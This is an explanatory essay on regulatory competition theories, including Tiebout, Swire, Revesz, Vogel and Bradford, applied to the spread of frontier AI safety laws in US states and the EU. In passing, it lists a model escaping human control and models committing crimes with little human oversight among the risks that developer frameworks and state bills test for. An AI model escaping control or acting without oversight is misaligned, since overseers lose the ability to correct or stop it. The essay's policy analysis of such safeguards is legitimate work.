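# Regulatory Competition, the California Effect and the Spread of AI Safety Rules

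## Regulatory competition and the rules at stake in frontier AI

Regulatory competition occurs when governments set rules to attract or keep mobile firms, capital or people. Economists and political scientists have studied it in taxation, environmental protection, banking and company law, but they still disagree about whether it leads to rules that suit citizens better, rules weaker than anyone wants, or stricter rules. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is a recent case. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies covering developments through June 2026, California, New York and Illinois have approved safety rules for the companies that build such models. The European Union has written its own rules, and the US federal government has opposed state rules as a burden on innovation.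 The older research can help assess whether strict rules are more likely to spread or to drive developers elsewhere and lose support at home.

### Tiebout's model

The theory began with town services. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, took up a problem that the economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had posed about public goods, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A rational voter understates how much he wants such a good and hopes to enjoy it while others pay the tax, so a government has no way to learn the true demand. Tiebout's answer was that the problem eases for services such as schools, police and parks, because towns supply them and towns differ. A household that moves to the town with the taxes and services it likes best reveals its preference by moving, much as a shopper does by buying. He needed seven assumptions:

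1. Households are fully mobile and move to the community that best fits their fixed preferences.
2. They know how communities differ in taxes and services, and they act on it.
3. There are many communities to choose from.
4. Jobs tie nobody down; everyone lives on dividends.
5. One community's services neither help nor harm its neighbours.
6. Every bundle of services has a community size at which it costs least per resident, because something (land, or the length of a beach) is fixed.
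7. Communities below that size try to attract residents, and communities above it do the opposite.

Households then sort themselves among communities, and the more numerous and varied the communities, the closer each household comes to what it wants. Tiebout held each community's taxes and services fixed, so the efficiency comes from households choosing among communities, not from governments changing their taxes and services to compete.

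Tiebout relaxed some of his own assumptions. Moving costs money, and the more it costs, the less well people sort themselves among towns. Towns also affect their neighbours. A town benefits when the next town sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease, and suffers when the next town enforces the law poorly. He accepted that large enough spillovers may require some form of joint government.

Later writers extended the model from households to firms and from services to regulation. In *Regulatory Co-opetition*, Geradin and McCahery (2005) describe this version, where governments supply legal products at a price and firms are customers who can leave. Its proponents claim that the results are efficient if borders stay open and no jurisdiction shifts the harm from its lenient rules onto others. In the standard example, a state violates the second condition by exempting a kind of pollution because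 the wind will carry it over the border. Geradin and McCahery reject the presumption in favour of decentralised rules, and Radaelli, in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, judges that the full set of preconditions is rarely met, even in integrated markets.

Frontier AI badly violates the spillover condition. The state laws that CSIS compared target events that kill more than 50 or 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack or biological weapon made with a model's help could strike outside the state where the developer pays its taxes. That state gets the jobs and revenue while people elsewhere bear much of the risk, so its voters have less reason to demand as much caution as the whole affected population would choose.

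### Races and effects

In a race to the bottom, jurisdictions lower their standards in response to one another until all are worse off than they would be under a common higher standard. Radaelli explains this as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Whatever the other does, each gains by relaxing its standards, because doing so attracts or keeps mobile capital. Both therefore relax them, and neither gains the capital it hoped to attract.

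"Race to the top" has two meanings, and writers do not always say which they mean. In most political economy, it means that rules tighten successively as jurisdictions or firms respond to a stricter one. Geradin and McCahery report that advocates of decentralisation use it to mean that competition weeds out inefficient rules, which may leave the surviving rules stricter or looser than before. This second sense matters most in company law. American corporations may incorporate in any state, even one where they do no business, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect* (2017) contrasts the view that this pushes states toward laws that are best for shareholders with the opposing race-to-the-bottom view. The term "Delaware effect" comes from the race-to-the-bottom view and refers to the downward pull attributed to jurisdictions that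 compete for firms by offering lenient law.

The California effect is the reverse, in which a large, strict market pulls standards up elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel developed the idea in 1995. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, named this pull the Brussels effect when the rules come from the European Union. She distinguished two forms. In de facto spread, firms apply one jurisdiction's rule in other places without any legal duty to do so. In de jure spread, other legislatures enact a similar rule, often, in Bradford's account, because exporters who already comply want their domestic rivals to bear the same cost.

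There is little evidence for a general race to the bottom. Vogel and Kagan (2004), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, observed that the public tends to take such a race for granted, while virtually all scholars who have examined it dispute it. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) survey the field in *Regulatory Races*. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) examined environmental rules in 24 countries from 1970 to 2005 and found that standards rose, though that result does not show what raised them. Radaelli also thinks the record favours Vogel's prediction over the pessimistic one, but he cautions against both that firms and governments move far less readily than models of races assume. Plant location, for instance, depends heavily on labour costs, market access and local opposition.

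### Four routes to similar standards

Separating the causes of convergence requires a precise definition of it. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, define it as a fall over time in the standard deviation of the rules across jurisdictions, and its direction as the shift in their mean. Suppose three states score 2, 5 and 8 on some scale of strictness, which gives a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. If they move to 6, 7 and 8, the mean rises to 7 and the deviation falls to 0.8, which is convergence at the top. If they move to 4, 7 and 10, the mean also rises to 7 but the deviation does not change, so all three have tightened their rules without converging. The measure covers only government programmes, so it would miss de facto spread, in which firms follow one strict rule everywhere even if the statutes stay as far apart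 as before.

Holzinger and Knill treat the pull of a large market as part of regulatory competition, while Schneiberg and Bartley (2008) list market-driven "trading up" as a separate dynamic. Separating them is better for testing because a firm that threatens to leave a jurisdiction has a different motive from one that wants to keep selling in a large market. The predicted directions below come mainly from Holzinger and Knill, and the evidence to look for follows from the conditions under which each route should operate.

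| Route | Which way it pushes standards | Evidence that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for mobile firms | Down, for rules on how a product is made; little effect where compliance is cheap | Firms move or make a credible threat to; a government relaxes its rule after a rival does, and officials give relocation as the reason; rules that bind a product wherever its maker sits do not weaken |
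| Access to a large market | Up, if the strict market can shut out products that do not comply and one version for all markets is cheaper than several; otherwise down or nowhere | Firms follow the strict rule elsewhere before any law there requires it; those that sell most to the strict market change first; exporters lobby their home governments to match the rule |
| Imitation | Either way; up when an international body promotes the strictest model | Later laws share wording, drafters or advisers with earlier ones; adopters include places with no developers to lose and no exporters to please |
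| Harmonisation by a higher authority | Up under a binding minimum; toward the middle under a single uniform rule, which drags strict jurisdictions down | A legal duty comes before the change; only jurisdictions under that authority change, and they do so around its deadline |

Governments can also adopt similar rules independently when they face the same new technology and choose the same obvious response. Holzinger and Knill compare this to people opening their umbrellas at the same moment in a rainstorm without copying one another. Such coincidence usually explains only broad similarity, since the details of a rule leave many choices open. Two states that adopt the same numerical threshold and the same reporting deadline for AI probably did not act independently.

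### Frontier developers and their frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Statutes define the term with numerical thresholds, usually for the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and often for the developer's revenue. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations, and its AI Office can also designate models below that threshold. According to CSIS, New York's final text applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have at least $500 million in annual revenue, the criterion that California's SB 53 had set.

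Few companies have the computing power, expertise and money to work at this level. CSIS names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as the firms whose comments reached regulators in every jurisdiction it studied. Microsoft and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, also work at this level. In 2026 they and Google DeepMind agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that a comparatively cheap model could also worry legislators. It is less certain how many firms the numerical thresholds cover. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 operations, all from xAI or OpenAI, and about fifteen more above 10^25. The count includes only models whose training compute outsiders can estimate, so it is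 better read as a minimum.

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. State bills often call it a safety and security protocol. Typically, the developer names the harms it wants to prevent, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, or a model escaping human control. It sets thresholds that sort the risk into tiers and states which tiers it will accept. It then assesses each model against those thresholds and applies safeguards where the results require them. Many of the laws require developers to review the document, generally at least once a year.

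These documents were voluntary before laws required them. Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024, and CSIS describes the laws that followed as close to what industry was already doing. This matters for the first row of the table because Holzinger and Knill expect no competitive pressure on a rule that adds little to production costs, and a duty to publish a document that a company has already written adds very little.

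### The rules in dispute

Publication is therefore the least contested kind of rule. CSIS compared nine texts (six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic), and all nine call for a framework, its publication at least in redacted form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Every text except Anthropic's proposal also includes security rules, which require a developer to protect its systems and above all its model weights. These are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and a thief could copy them.

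The testing provisions in the state bills cover only weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control and, in most of the bills, loss of control. The EU Code adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. California and Illinois generally allow 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours when someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The EU Code covers many more kinds of incident, but allows ten days to report a death. Neither regime is clearly stricter on reporting, which illustrates Radaelli's complaint that "top" and "bottom" are slippery and loaded terms.

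Legislators have given way most visibly on audits. An audit rule requires developers to submit to outside evaluation, and its supporters, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, object to companies evaluating themselves. California and New York both included the requirement in drafts but removed it before enactment, while Illinois kept it. The EU Code requires outside evaluation but exempts developers whose model is similar to one already judged safe or who cannot find qualified experts.

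Rules on pausing would require a developer to stop training a model, or withdraw it, once the risk passed some limit. The closest equivalent in the American bills was the shutdown provision in S.B. 1047, which California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. No newer bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has revived that provision.

So the costly duties were dropped and the cheap ones survived. Competition for mobile firms would produce this result, but so would ordinary lobbying, and CSIS reports industry opposition without showing that any legislature softened its bill for fear of losing a company. The table's first row requires evidence of either a credible exit threat (a firm's threat to move its activity or withhold its product because of a rule) or a government that relaxed its rule because another had done so.

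CSIS doubts that the EU exported the surviving rules and attributes their similarity to other causes. President Biden's 2023 executive order supplied the compute threshold that most state bills still use and that EU negotiators took as a benchmark. The same experts also worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Bengio campaigned for S.B. 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani co-wrote California's official report on frontier AI policy and was vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups. This overlap is good evidence for the imitation route, but it does not exclude the market route, because the largest developers sell in all of these places and might have settled on one set of practices for that reason alone.

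## How the threat to relocate can lower standards

A firm's threat to relocate can lower standards when the firm would gain by leaving and the government would lose more from its departure than from a weaker rule. Economists and lawyers developed this reasoning for factories and pollution, and it also applies to AI developers, though the quantities differ.

### The firm's calculation and the government's

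Suppose a state adopts a safety rule that its neighbour lacks. Compliance takes staff, testing and time, and a firm can avoid some of that cost by moving. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, gives the condition: a firm relocates whenever the move costs less than it will save on compliance. In symbols, it moves if

A − B > M

where A is the cost of complying at home, B the cost of complying at the destination and M the cost of moving.

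Suppose a rule costs a firm 80 more at home than elsewhere over the life of an investment, and moving would cost 60. The firm will move. The government can keep it by narrowing the gap to 60, a concession worth 20, without fully matching its neighbour. But the firm knows its moving cost far better than officials do. If it persuades them that moving would cost only 10, they will concede 70.

The cost of relocating depends on what has to move. Reincorporating in another state is mostly paperwork, but a research laboratory has to bring its staff, and threats to leave California probably depend on the cost of moving the laboratory. If a rule applies to a model wherever its developer is based, relocating does not reduce the cost of complying with it.

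The government's condition is

p × V > s × H

Here V is the firm's value to the state in wages and taxes, H is the total expected harm from loosening the rule, and s is the share of that harm that falls inside the state. Loosening the rule raises the chance that the firm comes or stays by p.

In another invented example, the firm is worth 100 to the state and the total harm is 200, a tenth of it local. The state gains from loosening its rules if 100p is greater than 20, which means p is above 0.2. At p = 0.5, the state gains 50 and bears 20 of the harm, for a net gain of 30, while people elsewhere bear the other 180.

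Because p measures how much loosening the rules changes the probability that the firm stays, it depends heavily on whether the firm is bluffing. If the firm would stay nine times in ten anyway, loosening can raise that probability by at most 0.1, and in this example the state should then refuse.

Equivalently, loosening pays when p exceeds sH/V, so the threshold is proportional to the local share of the harm. If the full harm of 200 fell inside the state, the threshold would be 2, and the state would never loosen because a probability cannot exceed 1. With a quarter of the harm local, the threshold is 0.5, and with a hundredth it is 0.02.

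Catastrophic risks are at the low end of this range because their harm reaches well beyond the developer's state. The expected harm of 200 could be a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 200,000. A governor whose state holds one in a hundred of the people exposed would prefer a weaker rule if she believed it raised the chance of keeping the developer by more than two percentage points. Swire adds that harm also falls on later generations, whom current voters and officials represent imperfectly.

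Governments have responded to this incentive in their air pollution policies. The legal scholar Richard Revesz argued in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997) that the US Clean Air Act of 1970 encouraged states to export their pollution, because it limited the concentration of pollutants in the air, and tall smokestacks carry pollutants away. The number of American smokestacks taller than 500 feet rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985.

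### Two governments and one firm

Once a second government can respond, the two can fall into the prisoner's dilemma that Radaelli described, in which both relax their rules and neither gains any industry.

Spillovers make this worse. In an extension of the invented example, two equally attractive states compete for one firm, which is worth 100 to whichever state hosts it and can settle in either at no cost. If both states are strict or both are lax, each has an even chance of hosting the firm. If only one loosens its rules, the firm goes there. A loosely regulated firm causes an expected harm of 200 wherever it is, of which 20 falls on each of the two states and 160 on everybody else.

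| | State B keeps its rule | State B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps its rule** | A 50, B 50 | A −20, B 80 |
| **State A loosens** | A 80, B −20 | A 30, B 30 |

Each state does better by loosening its rules, whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 when they could have had 50. The top right cell matters most for AI. Once B has loosened its rules, A's strict rules protect nobody, because the harm reaches A from B's territory, and A has also lost the firm. If the host state bore all 200 of the harm, a state that loosened alone would end up at −100, so neither would loosen first.

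The table depends on the assumptions that the firm will go to the laxer state and that each government sets its rule to win the firm. Either assumption could be wrong.

### How often both conditions hold

In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux argue that a race occurs only if firms move across borders in response to differences in the costs and benefits of regulation, and governments shape their rules to influence those moves. After surveying labour regulation, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance, they conclude that these two conditions rarely hold together. Much more often, political pressures inside each jurisdiction produce a patchwork of rules that resembles Tiebout's sorting. Where rules do converge, the cause is more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation than a race.

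One of the two conditions can also hold without the other, and the best evidence of this comes from environmental law. The legal scholar Kirsten Engel surveyed people who set or influence state environmental standards, and Revesz reports her results. Nearly a third of the regulators said their state had changed a standard when another state's was less stringent, and somewhat fewer said it had done so when another state's was more stringent. A substantial minority of states relaxed standards to attract industry. Yet studies of plant location find that environmental rules have only a small effect on where firms go. Engel concluded that these states accept more pollution and get no new industry in return.

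Revesz answered that a small effect on location is still an effect, that the survey did not ask about decisions to expand existing plants, and that relaxing a rule does harm only if the rule was not already too strict. These objections fairly limit what the survey can prove, but officials may still give way to a threat the firm would not have carried out. A weakened AI bill is therefore poor evidence that the developers would have left.

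Belief in a race to the bottom is stronger in labour law scholarship than the evidence justifies. Willborn, in *Labor Law and the Race to the Bottom* (2014), counted 73 American labour law articles since 2001 that took a position on the idea. Sixty-one accepted it, most of them in a paragraph or less. Of 23 articles in economics and political science, 16 rejected it, nearly all after extended analysis. Willborn regards his counts as suggestive and does not deny that races happen. One reason to doubt that they are general is that some labour rules may leave employers better off. Workers' compensation, for example, may pay for injuries faster and more cheaply than the alternatives, and a firm has no reason to relocate to escape a rule that saves it money.

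Banks respond more strongly than manufacturers to differences in regulatory strictness. Temesvary (2023) cites earlier findings that these differences strongly affect bank capital flows and cross-border mergers. But research described on the London School of Economics blog found that conditions in the acquirer's home country mainly drove bank takeovers, and that acquirers from tough regimes did not necessarily pick countries with the poorest regulation. Similarly, *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law* (Eldar and Magnolfi, 2020) found that most firms dislike laws that shield managers from takeovers and liability.

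It is uncertain how far this applies to frontier AI. Evidence about plants and banks describes the average behaviour of many firms, but there are so few frontier developers that one departure could account for most of a state's loss. Officials who can name every firm they might lose are also more likely to write rules with those firms in mind. The second condition may therefore hold more often for AI than in the fields that Carruthers and Lamoreaux surveyed, whether or not the first does.

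### Revesz's case for competition

Revesz's main objection to the race-to-the-bottom argument is that lower standards may not be a loss. In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (1997), he adopts the comparison of governments to sellers, in which they sell the right to locate within their borders. Since competition among ordinary sellers usually benefits society, he argues that anyone who thinks competition among states harms it should show which difference between the two markets causes the harm.

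He supports this with a 1988 model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab. In the model, many jurisdictions produce the same good, and capital moves freely between them but workers do not move. More capital raises wages. Each jurisdiction chooses a tax on capital and a limit on pollution, and no pollution crosses a border.

The tax settles at the level that just covers the public services capital uses, such as fire protection. A higher tax drives out capital and costs residents more in wages than it raises in revenue, while a subsidy costs more than it adds to wages. The pollution limit settles where one more unit of clean air is worth as much to residents as the wages they would give up for it. Both choices are best for society as well as for the residents, because moving capital cannot raise total output when the net tax is the same everywhere, and because all the pollution stays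 at home, so residents bear all the costs and receive all the benefits of the limit they choose.

Revesz admits that the result changes with the assumptions, but stresses that it can change in either direction. A state that taxes capital above the cost of services will set pollution limits too loose, because each new plant brings extra revenue, while a state that hands out tax breaks will set them too tight, because each new plant costs it money. In the invented example, if the state spends 70 of the firm's 100 on tax breaks, the firm is worth only 30 to it, and the probability at which loosening pays rises from 0.2 to 0.67. By this reasoning, generous subsidies for AI developers would weaken the case for lenient safety rules.

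Of the cases Revesz discusses, those with few firms or states come closest to frontier AI, and in those cases his theory no longer supports competition between states. He accepts that a firm with enough market power to affect prices will get a standard that is too lax, and that a state with market power will impose one that is too strict. He also accepts a model by the economist James Brander in which two states compete for a single firm and regulate it too little. He would therefore expect weak rules for an industry of a few firms that can all move cheaply, unless some state offers something the firms cannot find elsewhere.

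He doubts that a common minimum standard would solve the problem. Suppose one state has weak pollution rules and strong worker protection, its rival has the reverse, and industry is content in both. A federal pollution standard raises costs only in the first state, which would naturally respond by weakening worker protection. Similarly, if governments could no longer compete on AI safety rules, they could still compete on taxes or liability. That might be acceptable, because losing tax revenue harms mostly a state's own residents, while weakening safety rules harms mostly other people.

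Revesz himself considers spillovers a compelling reason for federal regulation when the affected states cannot bargain their way to a solution, but he thinks such regulation should target only the harm that crosses state borders and leave the rest to the states. That limit matters little for severe AI risks, because most of the expected harm crosses state borders. It often crosses national borders too, so a federal rule would leave the same problem between countries.

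### Swire's reply

Swire was answering an earlier version of Revesz's argument, published in 1992. He agreed that competition usually produces laxer rules, but treated whether those rules are better or worse as a separate question. He then attacked the assumptions behind the view that they are better.

The first assumption is that officials can measure the trade-offs. In the Oates and Schwab model, regulators know how many plants a weaker standard will attract, how this will affect wages, how much pollution will follow, and how residents weigh wages against pollution. Swire thought this assumption was far from true for environmental law. It is even less true for frontier AI, because regulators have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate how much a weaker testing rule would add to the risk of one.

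His second objection is political. A rule's costs come early, in dollars, and fall on a few firms that know they are affected. Its benefits come later, are hard to price, and go to people who cannot tell that the rule helped them, because it only somewhat lowers their chance of harm. Unlike the firms, most of these people do not organise. Officials who want campaign funds, or credit for a new facility, have reason to side with the firms.

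Swire describes a rule as the result of a negotiation in which the firm can threaten to leave and knows its profits fairly precisely, while the state knows the value of protection only vaguely. If the state asks too much, the firm leaves, and if it asks too little, the firm accepts and the state never learns how much more it could have had, so the errors favour the firm. Swire also suspects that the perception of a prisoner's dilemma may matter more than its existence, because officials can mistakenly believe they are in one, or claim to believe it as an acceptable excuse for favouring industry.

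Revesz replied that none of this is a race to the bottom. He argued that officials who undervalue clean air will do so even if no firm can move, and that firms that outspend the public in a state capital may do so in Washington as well. National companies face no extra disadvantage when they lobby there, while citizens' groups must organise across a wider territory. The exchange did not settle whether the federal level does better, since Swire acknowledged that he had not made the comparison and Revesz left a full analysis for later work. Swire is more persuasive about how threats work. Revesz treats political weakness and mobility as separate problems, which simplifies the theory, but a threat to leave combines them, because a threat that officials cannot check is most useful to a firm that already has influence with them.

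Swire's account thus predicts weak rules for an industry of few, mobile, well-informed firms, even if the firms never move. It also allows that disasters that draw national attention, such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill before the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, let a diffuse majority overcome a concentrated industry for a while. Visible local harms can have the same effect, as when neighbours unite to block a foul-smelling dump. By that logic, a community might fight a noisy data centre but ignore the risks of the models trained inside it.

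### Magnuson's race to the middle

Both sides of that debate take it for granted that competing states try to stand out. Magnuson (2020), in *The Race to the Middle*, argues that they often try to fit in, for four reasons:

1. A state that copies an established law can see how it has worked elsewhere.
2. Companies prefer rules they already know, so a familiar law makes a state more attractive to them.
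3. A law that fits with other states' laws becomes more useful as more states adopt it.
4. A state with mainstream rules runs less risk that Congress will step in and override them.

The result, on his account, is mediocre but satisfactory law. It spares companies conflicting duties and limits movement toward either extreme. But a poor rule that many states already have can crowd out a better one that few have tried, and states experiment less. Companies and residents also lose some of the benefit of moving, because other states' laws are much the same.

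Magnuson's theory suggests that states regulating a few mobile developers will adopt similar, moderately strict rules rather than repeatedly weaken them. The second reason should be especially strong here, because a developer that sells nationwide faces every state's rules at once, and with so few companies in the industry, a legislature can easily learn which existing law they would prefer it to copy. The state AI laws do look alike, with shared frameworks and computing thresholds. But this similarity does not settle the matter, because the laws would look much the same if developers had bargained down a common standard. The reasons legislators gave while drafting would be better evidence.

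The fourth reason applies poorly to frontier AI. Staying in the mainstream protects a state when Congress objects to outliers, but the federal government has opposed state AI rules more generally. A state that copies its neighbours therefore gains little protection, because each copy adds to the body of state law that federal officials want to displace.

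## How access to a large market can raise standards

A country's rule about which products can be sold there applies to a firm wherever it makes them. If a country bans a toxic plastic in toys, a toy maker that moves its factory abroad still cannot sell toys containing that plastic in that country. It can change the toys or lose those customers, and if the market is large enough, it will usually change the toys. The California effect depends on firms making that choice.

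### Vogel's account

Vogel set out this theory in *Trading Up* (1995), which disputed the common view that free trade inevitably weakens health, safety and environmental rules. When a large, rich jurisdiction adopts a strict rule for a product, foreign manufacturers comply to keep selling there. Having paid to change the product, they lose little if their own government adopts the same rule, and they gain an advantage over domestic rivals that never exported. Consumer or environmental groups at home may already be asking for the stricter rule, and some manufacturers now support them.

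In *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, Vogel and Kagan call this a coalition of Baptists and bootleggers. The phrase comes from American restrictions on selling alcohol, which suited both Baptists, who objected to drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and wanted no legal competition.

Producers inside the strict jurisdiction can add to the pressure for stricter rules, since they often find its rules easier to meet than foreign firms do and so may gain from tightening them. Swire also points to a demonstration effect, which Vogel emphasises less. Once firms have met a strict rule in one place, they can no longer argue convincingly elsewhere that it is technically impossible or ruinously expensive.

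Vogel and Kagan list four circumstances that make the effect more likely:

1. The rule concerns the product and not how firms make it. Steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel from a clean one, so buyers gain nothing directly from a rule on furnaces.
2. The strict market is large compared with the exporter's home market.
3. Changing the product costs little compared with the value of access.
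4. The exporting country's main foreign market is significantly stricter than its own.

The effect's limit to product rules may help explain why Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, found that California had at best a minor influence on other states' overall spending on pollution control. The fourth circumstance explains why a large market could also pull standards down. Vogel and Kagan cite research on Canada, which tightened its car emission rules in response to California and the US government. At the time, 80% of Canadian exports went to the United States and 3% to Mexico, and the researchers observed that the pressure would have been quite different if the shares had been reversed.

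A strict market also loses influence if customers can shop elsewhere. Swire notes that residents of a small state, or of a city near a state border, can buy a banned product in a neighboring state. He gives the example of oil tankers. In 1990, Congress required them to have double hulls. If California alone had imposed that rule, shippers might have delivered their oil through other states.

### Bradford's five conditions

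Vogel's theory does not fully explain why some large markets have this influence and others don't. Bradford (2012) examined the question for the European Union in *The Brussels Effect*, and in a later version of the article she argued that market size alone could not explain the difference. She lists five conditions, all of which she considers necessary.

Access to a large market can raise standards only if firms would find that market hard to replace. This depends on what share of a firm's revenue comes from it and how easily the firm could sell the same goods elsewhere. Bradford reports that an EU directive on recycling scrapped cars barely affected American manufacturers, who sold virtually no cars in Europe, while Japanese and Korean manufacturers, who sold many there, adjusted.

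**Regulatory capacity.** Officials need the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that break those rules, above all by shutting the firms out of the market. If officials lack that power, a firm can ignore the rules and keep selling. In 2014, Bradford expected fast-growing Asian economies to need time to build this capacity, however large their markets became.

**Strict rules.** To raise standards elsewhere, a government must be willing to regulate strictly as well as able to regulate. A product that meets the strictest rule usually meets the weaker ones, so a firm that wants to sell a single version has to build it to the strictest rule. A weak rule in a large market allows a cheaper product but does not require anyone to make it. According to Bradford, the United States set the world's consumer and environmental standards until the 1980s, when the EU began to adopt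 tighter ones. If two jurisdictions are each stricter on a different point, a firm that cannot separate its markets may end up making a product that exceeds what either regulator required.

**Inelastic targets.** The rule must govern something that cannot move outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Consumers seldom emigrate because of a product rule, but capital moves more easily. If the EU taxed financial trades heavily, traders could trade elsewhere. When this condition holds, firms cannot credibly threaten to relocate, because even a free move would not lower their compliance costs.

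**Non-divisibility.** The other four conditions make firms comply inside the strict market, but the rule spreads only if firms apply it elsewhere. They do so if making separate versions for each market is impossible or costs more than making one version for all. Bradford's main example is REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Dow Chemical announced that all its output would comply, wherever it was sold, and Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95% of its production.

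Cost is only one possible obstacle to separate versions. Companies cannot merge in one country and stay apart in another, so the EU's decision in 2001 to block General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell ended the deal worldwide, although American authorities had cleared it. Other obstacles are technical. Farmers who want to grow one crop for Europe and a genetically modified one for everybody else have to keep pollen from drifting between fields and use separate equipment, storage and shipping containers. Some therefore grow only varieties that the EU has approved. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) added reputation, because some companies cannot risk letting customers elsewhere think that Europeans get better protection.

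Other products and activities are easy to divide. Film distributors gave DVDs region codes to vary content, price and release date by market. An employer can follow European rules on working hours in Europe and looser ones elsewhere. Divisibility can also change over time, since a firm that has to apply a strict rule everywhere has a reason to develop ways to separate its markets.

### The firm's decision

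These conditions can be turned into a calculation. Let p be the profit that a firm earns in the strict market before paying to meet the rule, and c the cost of meeting it there. After that, the firm can apply the rule everywhere at an extra cost e, or it can keep a separate version for the strict market at a cost F. It extends the rule if

e < F and c + e < p

It splits its product if

F < e and c + F < p

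Otherwise it leaves the strict market.

Suppose three firms each earn 100 in the strict market. To sell there, a soap maker has to replace an ingredient, a film distributor has to cut violent scenes, and a beef exporter has to stop using growth hormones.

| | c | e | F | Left if it extends | Left if it splits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soap maker | 30 | 10 | 25 | 60 | 45 | Extends |
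| Film distributor | 30 | 40 | 15 | 30 | 55 | Splits |
| Beef exporter | 80 | 40 | 25 | −20 | −5 | Leaves |

The soap maker sells the new soap everywhere because two production lines would cost more than the better ingredient. The distributor would lose 40 in sales by showing the cut film everywhere, so it pays 15 for two editions. The beef exporter loses money whether it changes all its cattle or keeps two herds. In a similar real case, the EU banned beef from hormone-treated cattle, and the United States kept its own rules and lost an important export market. Vogel and Kagan attribute this partly to the high cost of adjusting.

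The cost c affects whether the firm stays, but not whether it extends or splits, because the firm pays c in both cases. But a stricter rule usually raises e as well as c. If it raised the soap maker's e from 10 to 26, the firm would stop extending and run two production lines. A government can therefore tighten a rule, keep every firm in its market and still lose its influence on what they sell elsewhere.

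The cost of extending a strict market's rule to other markets often depends on how much a firm sells there, while the cost of making a separate version may be fixed. Suppose compliance adds $2 to the cost of each unit and a separate version costs $30. A firm that sells 10 units elsewhere will extend the rule, which costs it $20. A firm that sells 50 units elsewhere will make a separate version, because extending the rule would cost $100. The firms that depend most on the strict market should therefore be the first to apply its rule everywhere. If compliance is a one-off expense, such as a safety test of a design, the firm already pays it to sell in the strict market, so extending the rule costs almost nothing however much the firm sells elsewhere. For AI developers, the cost of a separate version depends largely on whether a rule affects the trained model or only the service built around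 it.

Extending a rule can also bring in money, which makes e negative. Customers may pay more for a product they trust, or firms may avoid the embarrassment of selling a less safe version abroad. Crum (2025) argues in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that AI companies have a particular reason to want regulation because they cannot create enough trust in their products by themselves.

Weak enforcement has the same effect as a smaller market. Suppose a firm that ignores the rule loses the strict market with probability q and faces no other penalty. It will comply only if the total cost of complying is less than q × p. The soap maker's total cost is 40 and its profit p is 100, so it will comply only if it thinks the chance of exclusion is above 40%.

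A threat to withdraw is empty when the firm would do better by staying. The soap maker keeps 60 if it stays, but officials who do not know its costs may believe that it would leave. Swire's point about bargaining therefore applies here too, although the firm is now threatening to withhold its product rather than to move its laboratory or plant.

### Why firms may follow a rule that their own country never adopts

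Vogel's account ends with a new law in the exporter's home country. Bradford argues that this last step often does not happen. Her examples are competition policy, privacy and food safety, where much global business followed EU rules while the United States kept its own.

Firms disagree about whether their home country should adopt a large export market's stricter standard. A soap maker that has already changed all its soap to meet that standard would pay nothing extra under such a law, but its rivals would. A small competitor that sells only at home benefits while the exporter alone bears the higher cost, so it will fight the law. The outcome depends on which of them has more influence.

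It is harder to predict whether firms that sell different versions in different markets will want a strict law at home. Suppose the film distributor's only other market is its home country, where it would lose 40 by showing the cut film. If the lost viewers would all stay at home, a law requiring the cuts would cost the distributor 25, because it would lose 40 but save the 15 it spends on a second edition. But if 30 of the 40 comes from viewers who would go to rivals showing uncut films, a law that bound the rivals too would prevent that part of the loss. The distributor would then lose only 10 and still save 15, so it would gain 5 from the law. An exporter may therefore want a strict law at home even though it would never follow the rule there voluntarily.

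Exporters that support a matching law at home may still dislike the foreign rule it copies. The soap maker would save 40 if the strict market repealed its rule. Bradford reports that most foreign companies strongly opposed EU rules such as REACH, which covered about 30,000 chemicals, and then adopted them because giving up the market would have cost more. Such a company might ask for a matching law at home, or it might try to weaken the rule in Brussels.

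Governments may also choose not to copy a rule because they think it costs more than it is worth, or because the products on sale already comply. Bradford notes that competition agencies in developing countries often rely on EU investigations, because when the EU blocks a merger, it is blocked for them too. This saves them money but leaves them dependent on someone else's decision. Protection is also less secure without a local law, since a firm that follows a rule voluntarily can stop when a separate version becomes cheaper.

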